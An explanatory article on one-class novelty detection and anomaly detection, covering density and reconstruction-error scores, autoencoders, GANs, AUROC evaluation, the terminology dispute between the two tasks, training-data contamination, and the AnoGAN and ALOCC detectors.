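# Novelty detection and anomaly detection: training generative models on one class and rejecting everything else

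## Learning from one class: the task and its first two scores, 1988 to 2014

Novelty detection is the machine learning task of deciding whether a new input is of the same kind as a given set of examples. In its one-class form, all the examples belong to a single class. For example, an engineer may want an alarm when a gearbox begins to fail, but have thousands of vibration recordings from healthy gearboxes and none from a gearbox about to fail. Inputs of the same kind as the training examples are called "in-class", and all others are called "out-of-class".

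The idea has had several names. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification". The phrase "one-class classification" came into use around 1990. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, a survey of methods for images, do not distinguish one-class classification from one-class novelty detection.

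Sometimes only one class is available for training because the others are rare or dangerous. Recording the sound of a broken machine, for example, could mean wrecking an expensive one. Sometimes the other classes do not exist yet, like "COVID2030", an example from Hayashi and colleagues. Sometimes there are too many of them, as when a phone that keeps checking whether its owner is holding it has to learn one person and reject everybody else. In all these cases the task assumes a clean training set, unlike the search for odd examples inside an unlabelled set that already contains some.

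A one-class detector consists of a score and a threshold. It gives each input x a score s(x), which is higher for stranger inputs, and rejects x when s(x) exceeds the threshold t. Setting t requires only in-class data. For example, if t is set so that 50 of 1,000 in-class examples held back from training score above it, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 5% of future in-class inputs. A miss is the opposite error, in which the detector accepts an out-of-class input. The miss rate cannot be estimated from in-class data alone.

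Lowering t reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) recommend a low t for medical diagnosis and fraud, where a miss has serious consequences. They warn against it for monitoring systems, which process so much data that even a modest false-alarm rate produces a large number of false alarms.

### Why an ordinary classifier does not work

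Training a two-class classifier f means minimising a sum of two average penalties, which Ruff and colleagues write as

R(f) = E_in[ℓ(f(x), +1)] + E_out[ℓ(f(x), −1)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 stands for in-class and −1 for out-of-class, and E_in and E_out are averages over in-class and out-of-class inputs. A one-class training set has no out-of-class inputs to average, so the second term drops out. As Hayashi and colleagues point out, a classifier can then trivially minimize the loss by answering +1 to every input. A neural network can do this by raising a single constant in its last layer, without using the image.

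Adding a few out-of-class examples helps, often considerably. But "everything else" has no typical member, so a few known faults may not resemble the next one. Another option is to invent examples by filling the second term with random points from the whole input space. This works for low-dimensional data but fails for images, because random pixels look like television static, and learning to tell cats from static does not help a classifier reject dogs.

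An assumption about where out-of-class inputs lie has to replace the missing term. The usual assumption is that they are spread uniformly over the input space, and this determines which region the detector should accept. Suppose the space has volume V and the detector accepts a region C. It then wrongly accepts a share vol(C)/V of out-of-class inputs. Minimising these misses means making C as small as possible while keeping, say, 95% of the in-class probability inside it. The smallest such region is the set of points where the in-class probability density p(x) exceeds some cut-off τ.

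Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as any point x with p(x) ≤ τ. This definition is useful only if the in-class data concentrate in a small part of the space, which they can do without having hard limits. A standard Gaussian, for example, extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

### Density

The obvious detector estimates p(x) from the training examples and rejects inputs where it is low. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, used this approach because industrial users hesitated to rely on neural networks when nobody could show that a network would stay reliable in routine use. An important source of errors was input unlike anything in the training data. Bishop fitted a density to the training inputs and used it to measure novelty alongside the working network. If the density at a new input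 fell below a threshold, the operator had reason to distrust the network's output. He tested this on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) applied the idea to medical signals in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a density made by summing several bell-shaped bumps, to recordings of "normal" states, adding bumps as the data required. They counted an input as novel if it fell outside a threshold, and used the detector to find epileptic seizures within a recording.

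If a detector uses a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and allows 5% false alarms, its cut-off is the density at ±1.96, about 0.058. It rejects a reading of 3, where the density is about 0.004. In practice people use s(x) = −log p(x) as the score, because the densities of images are extremely small. The logarithm preserves the ranking, and the minus sign gives stranger inputs higher scores. For a single Gaussian in several dimensions, this score ranks inputs by their Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in units that account for how the measurements vary together.

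The rule rejects a point if its density is too low, but never if it is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, found the same one-sided threshold in Bishop's paper and in several others from the mid-1990s. With a few sensor readings and a bell-shaped cloud of data, this looks harmless, because nothing seems suspicious about a point in the middle of the cloud.

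At the time, researchers worried more about dimension, the number of measurements in each example. The number of examples that a classical density estimate needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with dimension, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 measurements. Density estimation therefore remained a method for data with few measurements per example until neural networks could estimate density for images.

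Boundary methods avoid estimating the density p(x), which amounts to finding the accepted region for every possible threshold at once. The detector needs only one such region, so these methods fit it directly. Support vector data description, which Perera and colleagues credit to Tax and Duin (2004), finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training examples. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, it minimises R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, where R is the radius, n is the number of examples, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls outside the sphere (zero if it lies inside). The setting ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of examples left outside. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) instead finds the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. Both methods normally use a kernel, a similarity function that implicitly places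 the data in a richer space, where a sphere or flat surface corresponds to a curved boundary around the original data. With the common Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent. Neither provides a way to choose which features to measure, which is most of the difficulty with photographs.

### Reconstruction error

The other early score came from data compression. A method that compresses in-class examples well by exploiting their regularities should do poorly on examples that lack them.

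Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest case. PCA finds the few directions along which the training data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. To rebuild the example, one converts those positions back into the original measurements, and whatever does not fit the chosen directions is lost. Take two sensors whose readings scatter around zero and always nearly agree. PCA with one component keeps the diagonal line on which both readings are equal. A new pair (3, 3) lies on the line and comes back intact, with error 0. The pair (3, 1) comes back as (2, 2), and its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. The disagreement between the sensors shows up in the score although neither reading is unusual by itself. (The pair (100, 100) also gets error 0, however far it lies from the training data.)

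An autoencoder does the same with curved surfaces in place of flat ones. It is a neural network in two halves. The encoder, En, maps an input to a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder, De, maps the code back to something the size of the input. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

s(x) = ‖x − De(En(x))‖²

over the training examples. This is the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version, summed over pixels if x is an image. The same quantity, the reconstruction error, then serves as the novelty score for new inputs.

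Without some restriction, the network could copy its input and have zero error on everything, so the error would be useless for detecting novelty. The standard restriction is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and its code might have 32. To reconstruct the image from so few numbers, the network has to exploit what the training images have in common. Ruff and colleagues note that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder recovers exactly the subspace that PCA finds.

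Researchers introduced autoencoders in the 1980s, mainly to compress data. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, used one as a classifier. Their system, Hippo, learned to reconstruct examples of only one class, and it classified a new input by how well it could reconstruct it. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. Japkowicz (2001), in *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, summarized how the autoencoder had compared with an ordinary supervised network in the 1995 results. The autoencoder was more accurate on two of three real-world problems and as accurate on the third, even though it had learned from one class and the supervised network from both.

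The 2001 paper also gives the reasoning behind the method. It says that "if the network generalizes to a novel instance, then this instance must be positive", and that if the network fails to generalise, the instance must be negative. Part of this is ordinary machine learning. A network trained to rebuild in-class examples should rebuild new in-class examples too, and if it does not, the remedy is more data or a better network. The assumption that the network will rebuild examples from outside the class badly has no such backing. The training objective averages over in-class examples only, so no term in it rewards a large error on anything else. The same gap made the ordinary classifier useless. The bottleneck is supposed to fill this gap. The code doesn't have enough room for everything, so the network should use the room for the trained class and have none left for others.

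The errors of the two classes separated on these three problems, but that is thin evidence for a general law. It is unclear whether the bottleneck caused the separation, or whether the separation would persist with a larger network and richer data. Experiments with image networks later found many exceptions, but for about two decades there was little evidence against the belief. In *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014), Sakurada and Yairi tested autoencoders on simulated data and spacecraft telemetry, and detected subtle faults that linear PCA missed. Deep autoencoders later became one of the most common tools in the field, which Ruff and colleagues attribute to their long history and easy-to-use standard versions.

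### Denoising autoencoders, variational autoencoders and GANs

Most one-class detectors for images since then combine the plain autoencoder with ideas from three related networks.

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input and has to return the clean one. During training, the experimenter adds random noise ε to each example x, feeds x + ε to the network, and measures the error against x. Copying the input would keep the noise, so the network has to learn something about what clean in-class examples look like in order to move damaged inputs back towards them. Perera and colleagues describe the practical benefit as less over-fitting, meaning that the network depends less on accidental details of the training images. Denoising is also attractive for novelty detection because a network that moves inputs towards the trained class ought to distort an out-of-class input, which raises the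 reconstruction error.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling and, separately, Rezende and colleagues published in 2014, makes the code random. For each input x the encoder produces a small cloud of possible codes, a Gaussian with its own mean and spread. The network draws a code z from the cloud and decodes it. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the cloud for x and p(z) is a fixed standard Gaussian. The first term rewards good reconstruction; with the usual choice of a Gaussian decoder of fixed spread, it is the squared error again with the sign reversed, up to constants. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it penalises clouds that stray from the standard Gaussian. It packs the codes of the training examples into one known region of the latent space. Anyone can then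 generate new examples by drawing z from the standard Gaussian and decoding it, which a plain autoencoder does not reliably allow.

The whole expression is also a lower bound on log p(x), where p(x) is the density that the model assigns to x. For a trained model, this density is called the likelihood. A VAE therefore offers both early scores, since one can estimate an input's likelihood or measure how well the decoder reconstructs the input from its encoding. The likelihood has the neater theory, but in the experiments that Ruff and colleagues cite, it tended to detect anomalies less well than the reconstruction did.

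A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, has no encoder. Its generator G turns a random code z into an image. A second network, the discriminator D, receives an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real training example. Training pits them against each other through a single objective:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

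The first average runs over real examples x and the second over random codes z. Training D to increase this objective makes it output high numbers for real images and low ones for generated images. Training G to decrease the objective changes the generated images so that D gives them higher numbers. If D gives 0.9 to real images and 0.1 to generated ones, the objective equals 2 × log 0.9, about −0.21. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, the best D can do is output 0.5 for both, and the objective falls to 2 × log 0.5, about −1.39. In practice, training alternates small steps on D and on G, and it is notoriously unstable.

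GANs produced much sharper images than VAEs, but they are awkward for novelty detection because they give no likelihood for an input and have no way to encode it. Ruff and colleagues describe two workarounds. The first uses the discriminator D as the detector, since it already separates the trained class from the generator G's outputs, but those outputs may not resemble the inputs a detector will face. The second searches the latent space for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to the input x, and uses the remaining distance as the score. The search replaces the encoder, so the score is again a reconstruction error.

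### AUROC and the one-versus-rest protocol

The standard measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on where each detector sets its threshold. The curve plots the share of out-of-class inputs caught against the share of in-class inputs falsely rejected, across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a random out-of-class input gets a higher score than a random in-class one.

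Suppose three in-class inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two out-of-class inputs score 0.3 and 0.5. They form six pairs of one in-class and one out-of-class input. The out-of-class input scores higher in every pair except the one with 0.4 and 0.3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector ranks out-of-class inputs as more familiar than in-class ones.

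The AUROC of 0.83 summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a user still has to choose one. At a threshold of 0.25, this detector catches both out-of-class inputs but falsely rejects one of the three in-class inputs. At 0.45, it has no false alarms but misses one of the two out-of-class inputs.

Computing an AUROC requires a test set with labelled out-of-class examples. Researchers usually get these by withholding most classes of a labelled dataset from training. In the one-versus-rest protocol, they train on one class alone, then score a test set in which all the other classes count as out-of-class. They repeat this with each class in turn and average the results. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, is a common choice. Each of its ten rounds trains on 5,000 images of one class and tests on 1,000 in-class and 9,000 out-of-class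 images, which gives nine million pairs of one in-class and one out-of-class image.

The protocol is easy to run and reproduce, and nearly every paper on an image method reports a result from it. It tests a rather specific kind of novelty, because "everything else" consists of nine classes that the experimenter knows in advance, in photographs of the same size and from the same collection. An experimenter who adjusts a method until its test AUROC improves has in effect used the out-of-class labels that the method was supposed to do without. The classes also differ in what they depict, whereas reconstruction error on raw images sums differences between pixels. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats.

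## How novelty detection and anomaly detection came to be told apart

In the one-versus-rest protocol, every image is already labelled, so the experimenter can remove all the out-of-class images before training. In practice, people often start with a folder of images that nobody has checked and have to find the ones that don't belong.

Finding odd members of an existing set is the older problem. Ruff and colleagues date the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) starts from a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". That definition compares an observation with others in the same set. Bishop's 1994 pipeline monitor instead compared each new input with a training set collected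 beforehand.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library, separates the two tasks by whether the training data contain outliers. According to its *Novelty and Outlier Detection* page, an outlier detector learns from data that contain outliers and has to ignore them while fitting, while a novelty detector learns from data without outliers and then checks new observations for them. Outlier detection in this sense is anomaly detection on mixed data. An early version of the documentation already made this distinction.

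### The same 1,000 images, handled twice

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 images, of which 950 show cats and 50 show something else, and nobody knows which 50. Its contamination, meaning the share of out-of-class examples, is 5%.

A detector for mixed data fits a model to all 1,000 images and then scores the same images, so there is no separate test set and no need for new images. A user who guesses that about one image in twenty is an intruder can flag the 50 highest scores. If 40 of the flagged images are intruders, the detector has missed 10 intruders and wrongly flagged 10 cats.

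This approach assumes that outliers are rare, because the model treats whatever is common as normal, and that the model doesn't adapt to them during training. The user also needs a rough idea of what fraction of the images are outliers to decide how many to flag. The outliers must also be scattered. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the available outlier detectors look for points in sparse regions and cannot find outliers that form a dense cluster.

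The local outlier factor, a standard method for mixed data, can miss anomalies that form a cluster. It divides the average density around a point's nearest neighbours by the density around the point itself, so an isolated point gets a ratio well above 1. Suppose the 50 intruders are nearly identical photographs of one dog, and the method looks at 20 neighbours, the default its documentation recommends. The 20 nearest neighbours of each photograph are then other photographs of the same dog, with about the same density around them, so the ratio is about 1 and the method treats the photographs as normal.

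Now suppose somebody deletes the 50 intruders by hand. A novelty detector can train on 850 of the remaining cat photographs and use the other 100 to set a threshold for 5% false alarms. If the 50 dog photographs then arrived as new images, they would no longer be a problem, because a dense cluster is easy to reject when it lies where the training data are sparse. The threshold also doesn't depend on how many intruders will come, so it stays the same even if half of the next 1,000 images are dogs.

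The novelty detector, however, depends on a thorough check of the folder and on future cats resembling the 950. If the new photographs come from a different camera, it may start to reject cats. The mixed-data detector does not depend on what future images look like.

Outlier detection can be used to prepare the training data for novelty detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists dataset cleaning among the uses of outlier detection. If the mixed-data detector cleans the dataset instead of a person, deleting the 50 images it flags again leaves 950, but now 940 are cats and 10 are intruders. The novelty detector then trains on data that is about 1% contaminated, while its user believes the data is clean.

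### Names for the two tasks

Researchers broadly agree that both situations exist. They do not agree on what to call them.

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) distinguish the two tasks most sharply in *OCGAN*, which presents a one-class detector built from a GAN. In their usage, anomaly detection (or outlier detection) separates a given mixture of unlabelled in-class and out-of-class examples, while novelty detection trains on in-class examples only. Because the protocols differ, they call the two tasks "not comparable" and say that tools for one cannot replace tools for the other.

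A year earlier, Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018) had introduced the detector ALOCC in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*. They used "novelty detection" as an umbrella term for rare event detection, outlier detection and anomaly detection, reasoning that all three search for a concept that hardly appears in the data. Sabokrou later co-wrote the survey by Salehi and colleagues, whose usage is closer to OCGAN's. They write that training data for anomaly detection arrive unfiltered and may include abnormal samples, whereas the neighbouring fields assume clean data. They also acknowledge that people use the names interchangeably, and they review both tasks in one section.

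The definitions in the older surveys overlap. *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning* (2019) notes that neither term has a universal definition and takes one for each from a well-known survey. Chandola and colleagues (2009) define anomaly detection as finding patterns that do not conform to expected behaviour, which fits both versions of the cat folder. Markou and Singh (2003) define novelty detection as identifying data that a learning system was not aware of during training, which fits only the second. A 2014 review by Pimentel and colleagues is usually cited for a similar definition, in which novel test samples differ from the training set. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text, cites that review to argue that some earlier anomaly detection benchmarks are closer to novelty detection because they train only on normal text. *TAD-Bench* itself allows contaminated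 training sets.

The words "supervised" and "unsupervised" add to the confusion. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call training on clean data "semi-supervised anomaly detection" and training on mixed data "unsupervised", and scikit-learn does the same. But *Probabilistic Modeling for Novelty Detection with Applications to Fraud Identification* (2019) gives "unsupervised anomaly detection" as another name for novelty detection, so the phrase can refer to either task. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) associates anomaly detection with supervised methods, where both the normal and the anomalous class are known beforehand. Ruff and colleagues call it "confusing terminology" to describe learning from normal examples alone as semi-supervised, and reserve that word for training sets that contain some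 labelled examples, normal or anomalous, as well as unlabelled ones.

These differences are only in naming, but they mean that a reader can learn almost nothing about the training data from the phrase "anomaly detection" in a title and has to check the experimental set-up.

Ruff and colleagues also have a substantive reason for playing down the distinction. They write the distribution that produces the training data as

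P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the contamination. A clean training set is the special case η = 0. People are rarely certain that they have one, and usually just assume that most of their data are normal. The two settings then call for much the same models, with different assumptions about the size of η.

This is a good argument about training data, because it reduces a difference in kind to one of degree. But it leaves out the other half of the cat example. Whatever the value of η, a detector for mixed data scores the examples it was trained on, while a novelty detector scores new examples.

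### Defects and new classes

Some researchers also distinguish the tasks by what the odd input is and what should happen to it. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) say that anomaly detection looks for negative samples or peculiarities, while novelty detection looks for new concepts that the model should learn. Yang and colleagues similarly describe novel inputs as material for future learning, unlike the errors and frauds that anomaly detection looks for. They give planetary exploration as an example of novelty detection, and industrial inspection and spotting forged artworks as examples of anomaly detection.

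Ruff and colleagues illustrate the terms with cats. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still comes from the cat distribution. A newly created breed is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed and the model needs updating. They then drop the distinction and call all three anomalies, since the methods for finding them are essentially the same. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) also first distinguishes a novelty from an anomaly, on the grounds that a novelty counts as normal once detected, and then treats the two alike because they share most of their methods.

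It is reasonable for novelty detection and anomaly detection to share methods, provided the methods aren't expected to tell a defect from a new class. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023), which studies records of the requests that programs make to an operating system, points out that new users and rare queries are novel but normal. Most published anomaly detectors learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. The paper argues that they are really novelty detectors, and that a further mechanism has to decide whether the new behaviour is abnormal.

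A novelty score measures how badly an input fits the training data. In a factory, a cracked bottle and a bottle with a redesigned label may both score high, so the operator can't tell from the score alone that the first should be thrown away and the model retrained on the second.

Looking at many odd inputs together can supply the missing judgment. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information* (2020) defines novelties as test observations that share a specific pattern, and anomalies as observations that can be regarded as noise. Its method first learns the known groups from training data, setting aside implausible examples. It then models the test set as a mix of those groups and a flexible component for new ones, whose number is not fixed in advance. This requires a batch of test inputs, because a single input cannot reveal a shared pattern.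 According to the paper, the separation can still be "vague and somewhat philosophical". For example, a recurring fault also has a shared pattern, but the model should not learn it as a new class of healthy product.

Handling a genuinely new class is a separate problem. Tamang and colleagues describe open-world recognition, in which a system collects inputs it does not recognise, people label them, and the system learns each new class once it has enough examples.

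Yang and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, where an object of the right kind looks wrong on the surface (a scratched bottle), from semantic anomalies, where the object belongs to another class (a dog among cats). They treat novelty detection as the same problem as semantic anomaly detection, and note that some methods specialise in one kind or the other. This affects which detector to choose, because a good result on industrial defects is weak evidence that a detector will recognise a new class.

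### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

The detector described so far treats its training data as a single class, whereas in open-set recognition the training data contain several labelled classes. The system has to classify inputs from those classes and reject all other inputs. Salehi and colleagues describe novelty detection as the extreme case with one known class (K = 1). The system then only has to decide whether to reject each input.

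Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of finding inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It emerged as a field in 2017, after researchers noticed that neural classifiers are often confident about inputs unlike anything they trained on. Yang and colleagues regard OOD detection in classification as the same problem as open-set recognition. However, OOD detection allows a wider range of methods, including training on example outliers, which open-set researchers discourage.

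The benchmarks differ more than the definitions. Using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues show how to build a test for each task:

- For one-class novelty detection, follow the one-versus-rest protocol, with one digit as the trained class.
- For open-set recognition, train on six digits, tell those six apart, and reject the remaining four.
- For anomaly detection on mixed data, take all the images of one digit, hide a small number of other digits among them, and look for the hidden ones.

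Tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually use a second dataset. Typically, a model trains on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and then tries to reject images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The SVHN images differ from the training data in source as well as class.

The table shows the usual form of each task. The row for anomaly detection follows OCGAN's usage. Yang and colleagues would call that task outlier detection, and they use "anomaly detection" only for a task with separate training and test data.

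| Task | Is the training data clean? | Is the test set known in advance? | Score or label? | What is the odd input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Yes, by assumption; one class | No, new inputs arrive later | Score, which a threshold turns into a label | Usually a new class |
| Anomaly detection on mixed data | No, the odd examples are in it | Yes, it is the training set itself | Score for ranking, or a label for each example | Usually a defect, error or fraud |
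| Open-set recognition | Yes, by assumption; several labelled classes | No | A class label or "unknown" | A new class |
| OOD detection | Yes, by assumption; usually several labelled classes | No | A class label, plus a score for rejection | Usually a new class, sometimes a change in conditions |

The choice between a score and a label is the least important of the four differences. In the OCGAN paper, Perera and colleagues say that one-class classification must give each image a hard label, while novelty detection need only give it a score. They also note that a boundary method such as the one-class support vector machine can produce a score by using an input's distance from the boundary. Applying a threshold turns a score into a label.

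The difference between labels and scores matters for reading published results, because people evaluate them with different measures. Labels usually come with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of out-of-class inputs that the detector catches. A detector that catches 90% of out-of-class inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of in-class ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones on a test set with 100 of each, for an F1 of 0.9. With 900 in-class inputs and 100 out-of-class ones, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and its F1 would fall to about 0.64. Its AUROC would be the same on both test sets.

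### Comparable results and interchangeable tools

OCGAN's claim that the two tasks are not comparable holds up well for published results. In their image tests of "outlier detection", for example, Sabokrou and colleagues trained ALOCC on the target class with no outliers present. They compared it with methods designed to find outliers, taking some of those methods' scores from an earlier paper. Learning from clean examples is easier than learning from data in which the normal examples must first be identified, so part of any advantage ALOCC shows in such a comparison may come from the training data.

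The tools are partly interchangeable. The local outlier factor began as a method for mixed data, which contains both normal examples and anomalies, and scikit-learn lets users switch it to novelty detection with a single setting. The documentation warns against scoring the training examples in that mode because the results would be wrong. The one-class support vector machine can also run on mixed data, but it is sensitive to outliers and needs careful tuning. An autoencoder can be trained on mixed data too, but the anomalies can distort what it learns.

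With contamination η, an autoencoder's training objective becomes

(1 − η) E_in[s(x)] + η E_out[s(x)]

where s is the reconstruction error, and E_in and E_out are averages over the in-class and out-of-class training examples. The second term rewards the network for rebuilding intruders well, which is the opposite of what the detector needs.

Made-up numbers for the cat folder show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that partway through training the average error is 10 on cats and 60 on intruders. The objective is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5. Intruders make up 5% of the images but contribute 3 of the 12.5, or 24%. If the network can cut their error to 12 by letting the error on cats rise to 10.5, the objective falls to about 10.6, so training pushes the network that way. The gap between intruders and cats then shrinks from 50 to 1.5. Bouman and Heskes cite several papers which observed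 that autoencoders rebuild anomalies in their training data fairly easily, which makes the detector useless.

Contamination can also make the threshold too high. Suppose the 100 images held back for setting it include five intruders, and these have the five highest scores. A threshold that leaves five images above it will then be higher than every cat's score. The detector will raise few false alarms but miss more intruders than its user expects.

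Salehi and colleagues describe methods that partly remedy this contamination by filtering out suspicious examples during training, which relies on anomalies being rare. Ruff and colleagues note that accepting a smaller region of the input space also helps to exclude the contamination, though it often causes more false alarms.

The harm from contamination should depend on the task. On mixed data, the network has to flag images it trained on, so memorising those 50 images is enough to make it fail. In novelty detection, the contaminating images do harm mainly if the network learns from them to reconstruct other images of the same kind. That seems more likely with 50 dogs than with 50 assorted objects.

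Sabokrou and colleagues tested how their novelty detector, ALOCC, performs when abnormal examples contaminate its training data. They used Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and anything else that moves, such as a car, bicycle or skateboard, is abnormal. With clean training data, ALOCC had an equal error rate of 13%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of normal frames falsely flagged equals the share of abnormal frames missed, so lower is better. They then trained it on 90% normal and 10% abnormal data and wrote that the equal error rate "only dropped by 1.3%".

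They probably meant that contamination worsened performance, because they add that the result is still comparable to the best methods. Taken literally, though, their wording means that contamination improved the detector. If the 1.3% is in percentage points, the error rate would be 14.3% on the first reading and 11.7% on the second. If it is a relative change, the error rate moved by less than 0.2 points. The effect is small on any of these readings.

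This is a single result, at one level of contamination on one dataset. ALOCC takes its score from a discriminator, so the test does not show how well a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error would have worked with the same mixture. The test also did not require ALOCC to find the abnormal examples hidden in its own training data, the task OCGAN calls anomaly detection.

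## ALOCC, 2018: a reconstructor and a discriminator trained against each other

About a year before ALOCC, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) applied a GAN to novelty detection in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. They trained it on scans of healthy retinas and used it to pick out diseased ones. They knew of no earlier work that had used a GAN for this. Their system, AnoGAN, has no encoder, so it has to search for the latent code of each new image.

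### AnoGAN's search for the nearest healthy image

Schlegl and colleagues cut a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 healthy scans and trained a standard GAN on them. To score a new patch x, AnoGAN draws a random code z, generates the image G(z) and measures how far that image is from x. It then computes which small change to z would reduce the distance, makes the change, and repeats this for 500 steps. The generator G and the discriminator D stay fixed during the search. The final distance is the novelty score:

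A(x) = 0.9 · Σ|x − G(z)| + 0.1 · Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares f, the values in an intermediate layer of D. AnoGAN therefore uses the discriminator as a source of image features and ignores its real-or-fake output. Ideally, G can generate only healthy tissue, so the closest image to a patch containing fluid would be a healthy patch, and the fluid would show up in the difference.

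On 8,192 test patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased cases, AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89. The discriminator's output, applied directly to the patch, reached only 0.72, and an autoencoder trained together with a discriminator and scored with the same formula reached 0.73. Schlegl and colleagues explain that such autoencoders tend to "over-adapt on anomalous images", meaning they reconstruct diseased tissue too well. ALOCC would later combine the two weaker approaches, using both an encoder–decoder network and a discriminator's output.

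The search made AnoGAN slow. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (2018) timed it at 6,657 milliseconds per batch of MNIST digits on a GPU, compared with 8 milliseconds for a GAN variant with a trained encoder. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) reported 5 to 30 seconds per sample on a CPU. The same paper tried starting the search from an encoder's code. This often improved reconstructions considerably, but it did so for anomalous samples too, and detection frequently got slightly worse. So a generator trained on normal data can sometimes produce a fairly accurate copy of an anomaly if the search is good enough.

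In 2019, Schlegl and colleagues replaced the search with f-AnoGAN, which trains an encoder after training the GAN. Researchers still build on f-AnoGAN, for example in *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024).

### How ALOCC works

ALOCC avoids the search by feeding images, not random codes, into the generating network. Sabokrou and colleagues call this network R, for refinement or reconstruction. It consists of convolutional layers that encode an image, followed by layers that decode it. A second convolutional network, D, receives an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1. One round of training on an in-class image X goes as follows:

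1. Add random Gaussian noise to X, which gives a noisy image X̃.
2. Pass X̃ through R, which outputs a rebuilt image X′ = R(X̃).
3. Show D both the original X and the rebuilt X′, and adjust D so that its output rises for X and falls for X′.
4. Adjust R so that D's output for X′ rises and X′ moves closer to X.

The adversarial part of this is the GAN objective with R(X̃) in place of G(z):

min over R, max over D of E[log D(X)] + E[log(1 − D(R(X̃)))]

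With this objective alone, R could turn a noisy 3 into a clean but different 3, since D only checks whether the result looks like a real digit. Sabokrou and colleagues therefore add 0.4 times the squared error ‖X − X′‖² to the loss.

The two parts can pull in different directions. Suppose R produces a slightly blurred digit with a squared error of 0.5, and D gives it 0.2. Its loss is log(1 − 0.2) + 0.4 × 0.5, or about −0.02. A sharper digit with an error of 0.6 that gets 0.5 from D has a loss of log(1 − 0.5) + 0.4 × 0.6, about −0.45. The second is lower, so training favours the sharper digit even though it is a less faithful copy. (The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real.)

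An ordinary GAN may learn to generate only part of the training class, such as upright sevens but no slanted ones. Sabokrou and colleagues argue that R is less prone to this problem because it receives every training image directly as input.

They found it hard to tell from the loss curves when to stop training, so they used what they call a "subjective criterion". Training ends when R cleans noisy in-class images well enough that ‖X − X′‖² falls below a small number ρ.

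After training, the two networks can classify an input X by either of two rules. The first accepts X as in-class if D(X) exceeds a threshold. The second passes X through R first and accepts it if D(R(X)) exceeds a threshold. A high output means "in-class" under both rules, so the novelty score is D's output with the sign reversed.

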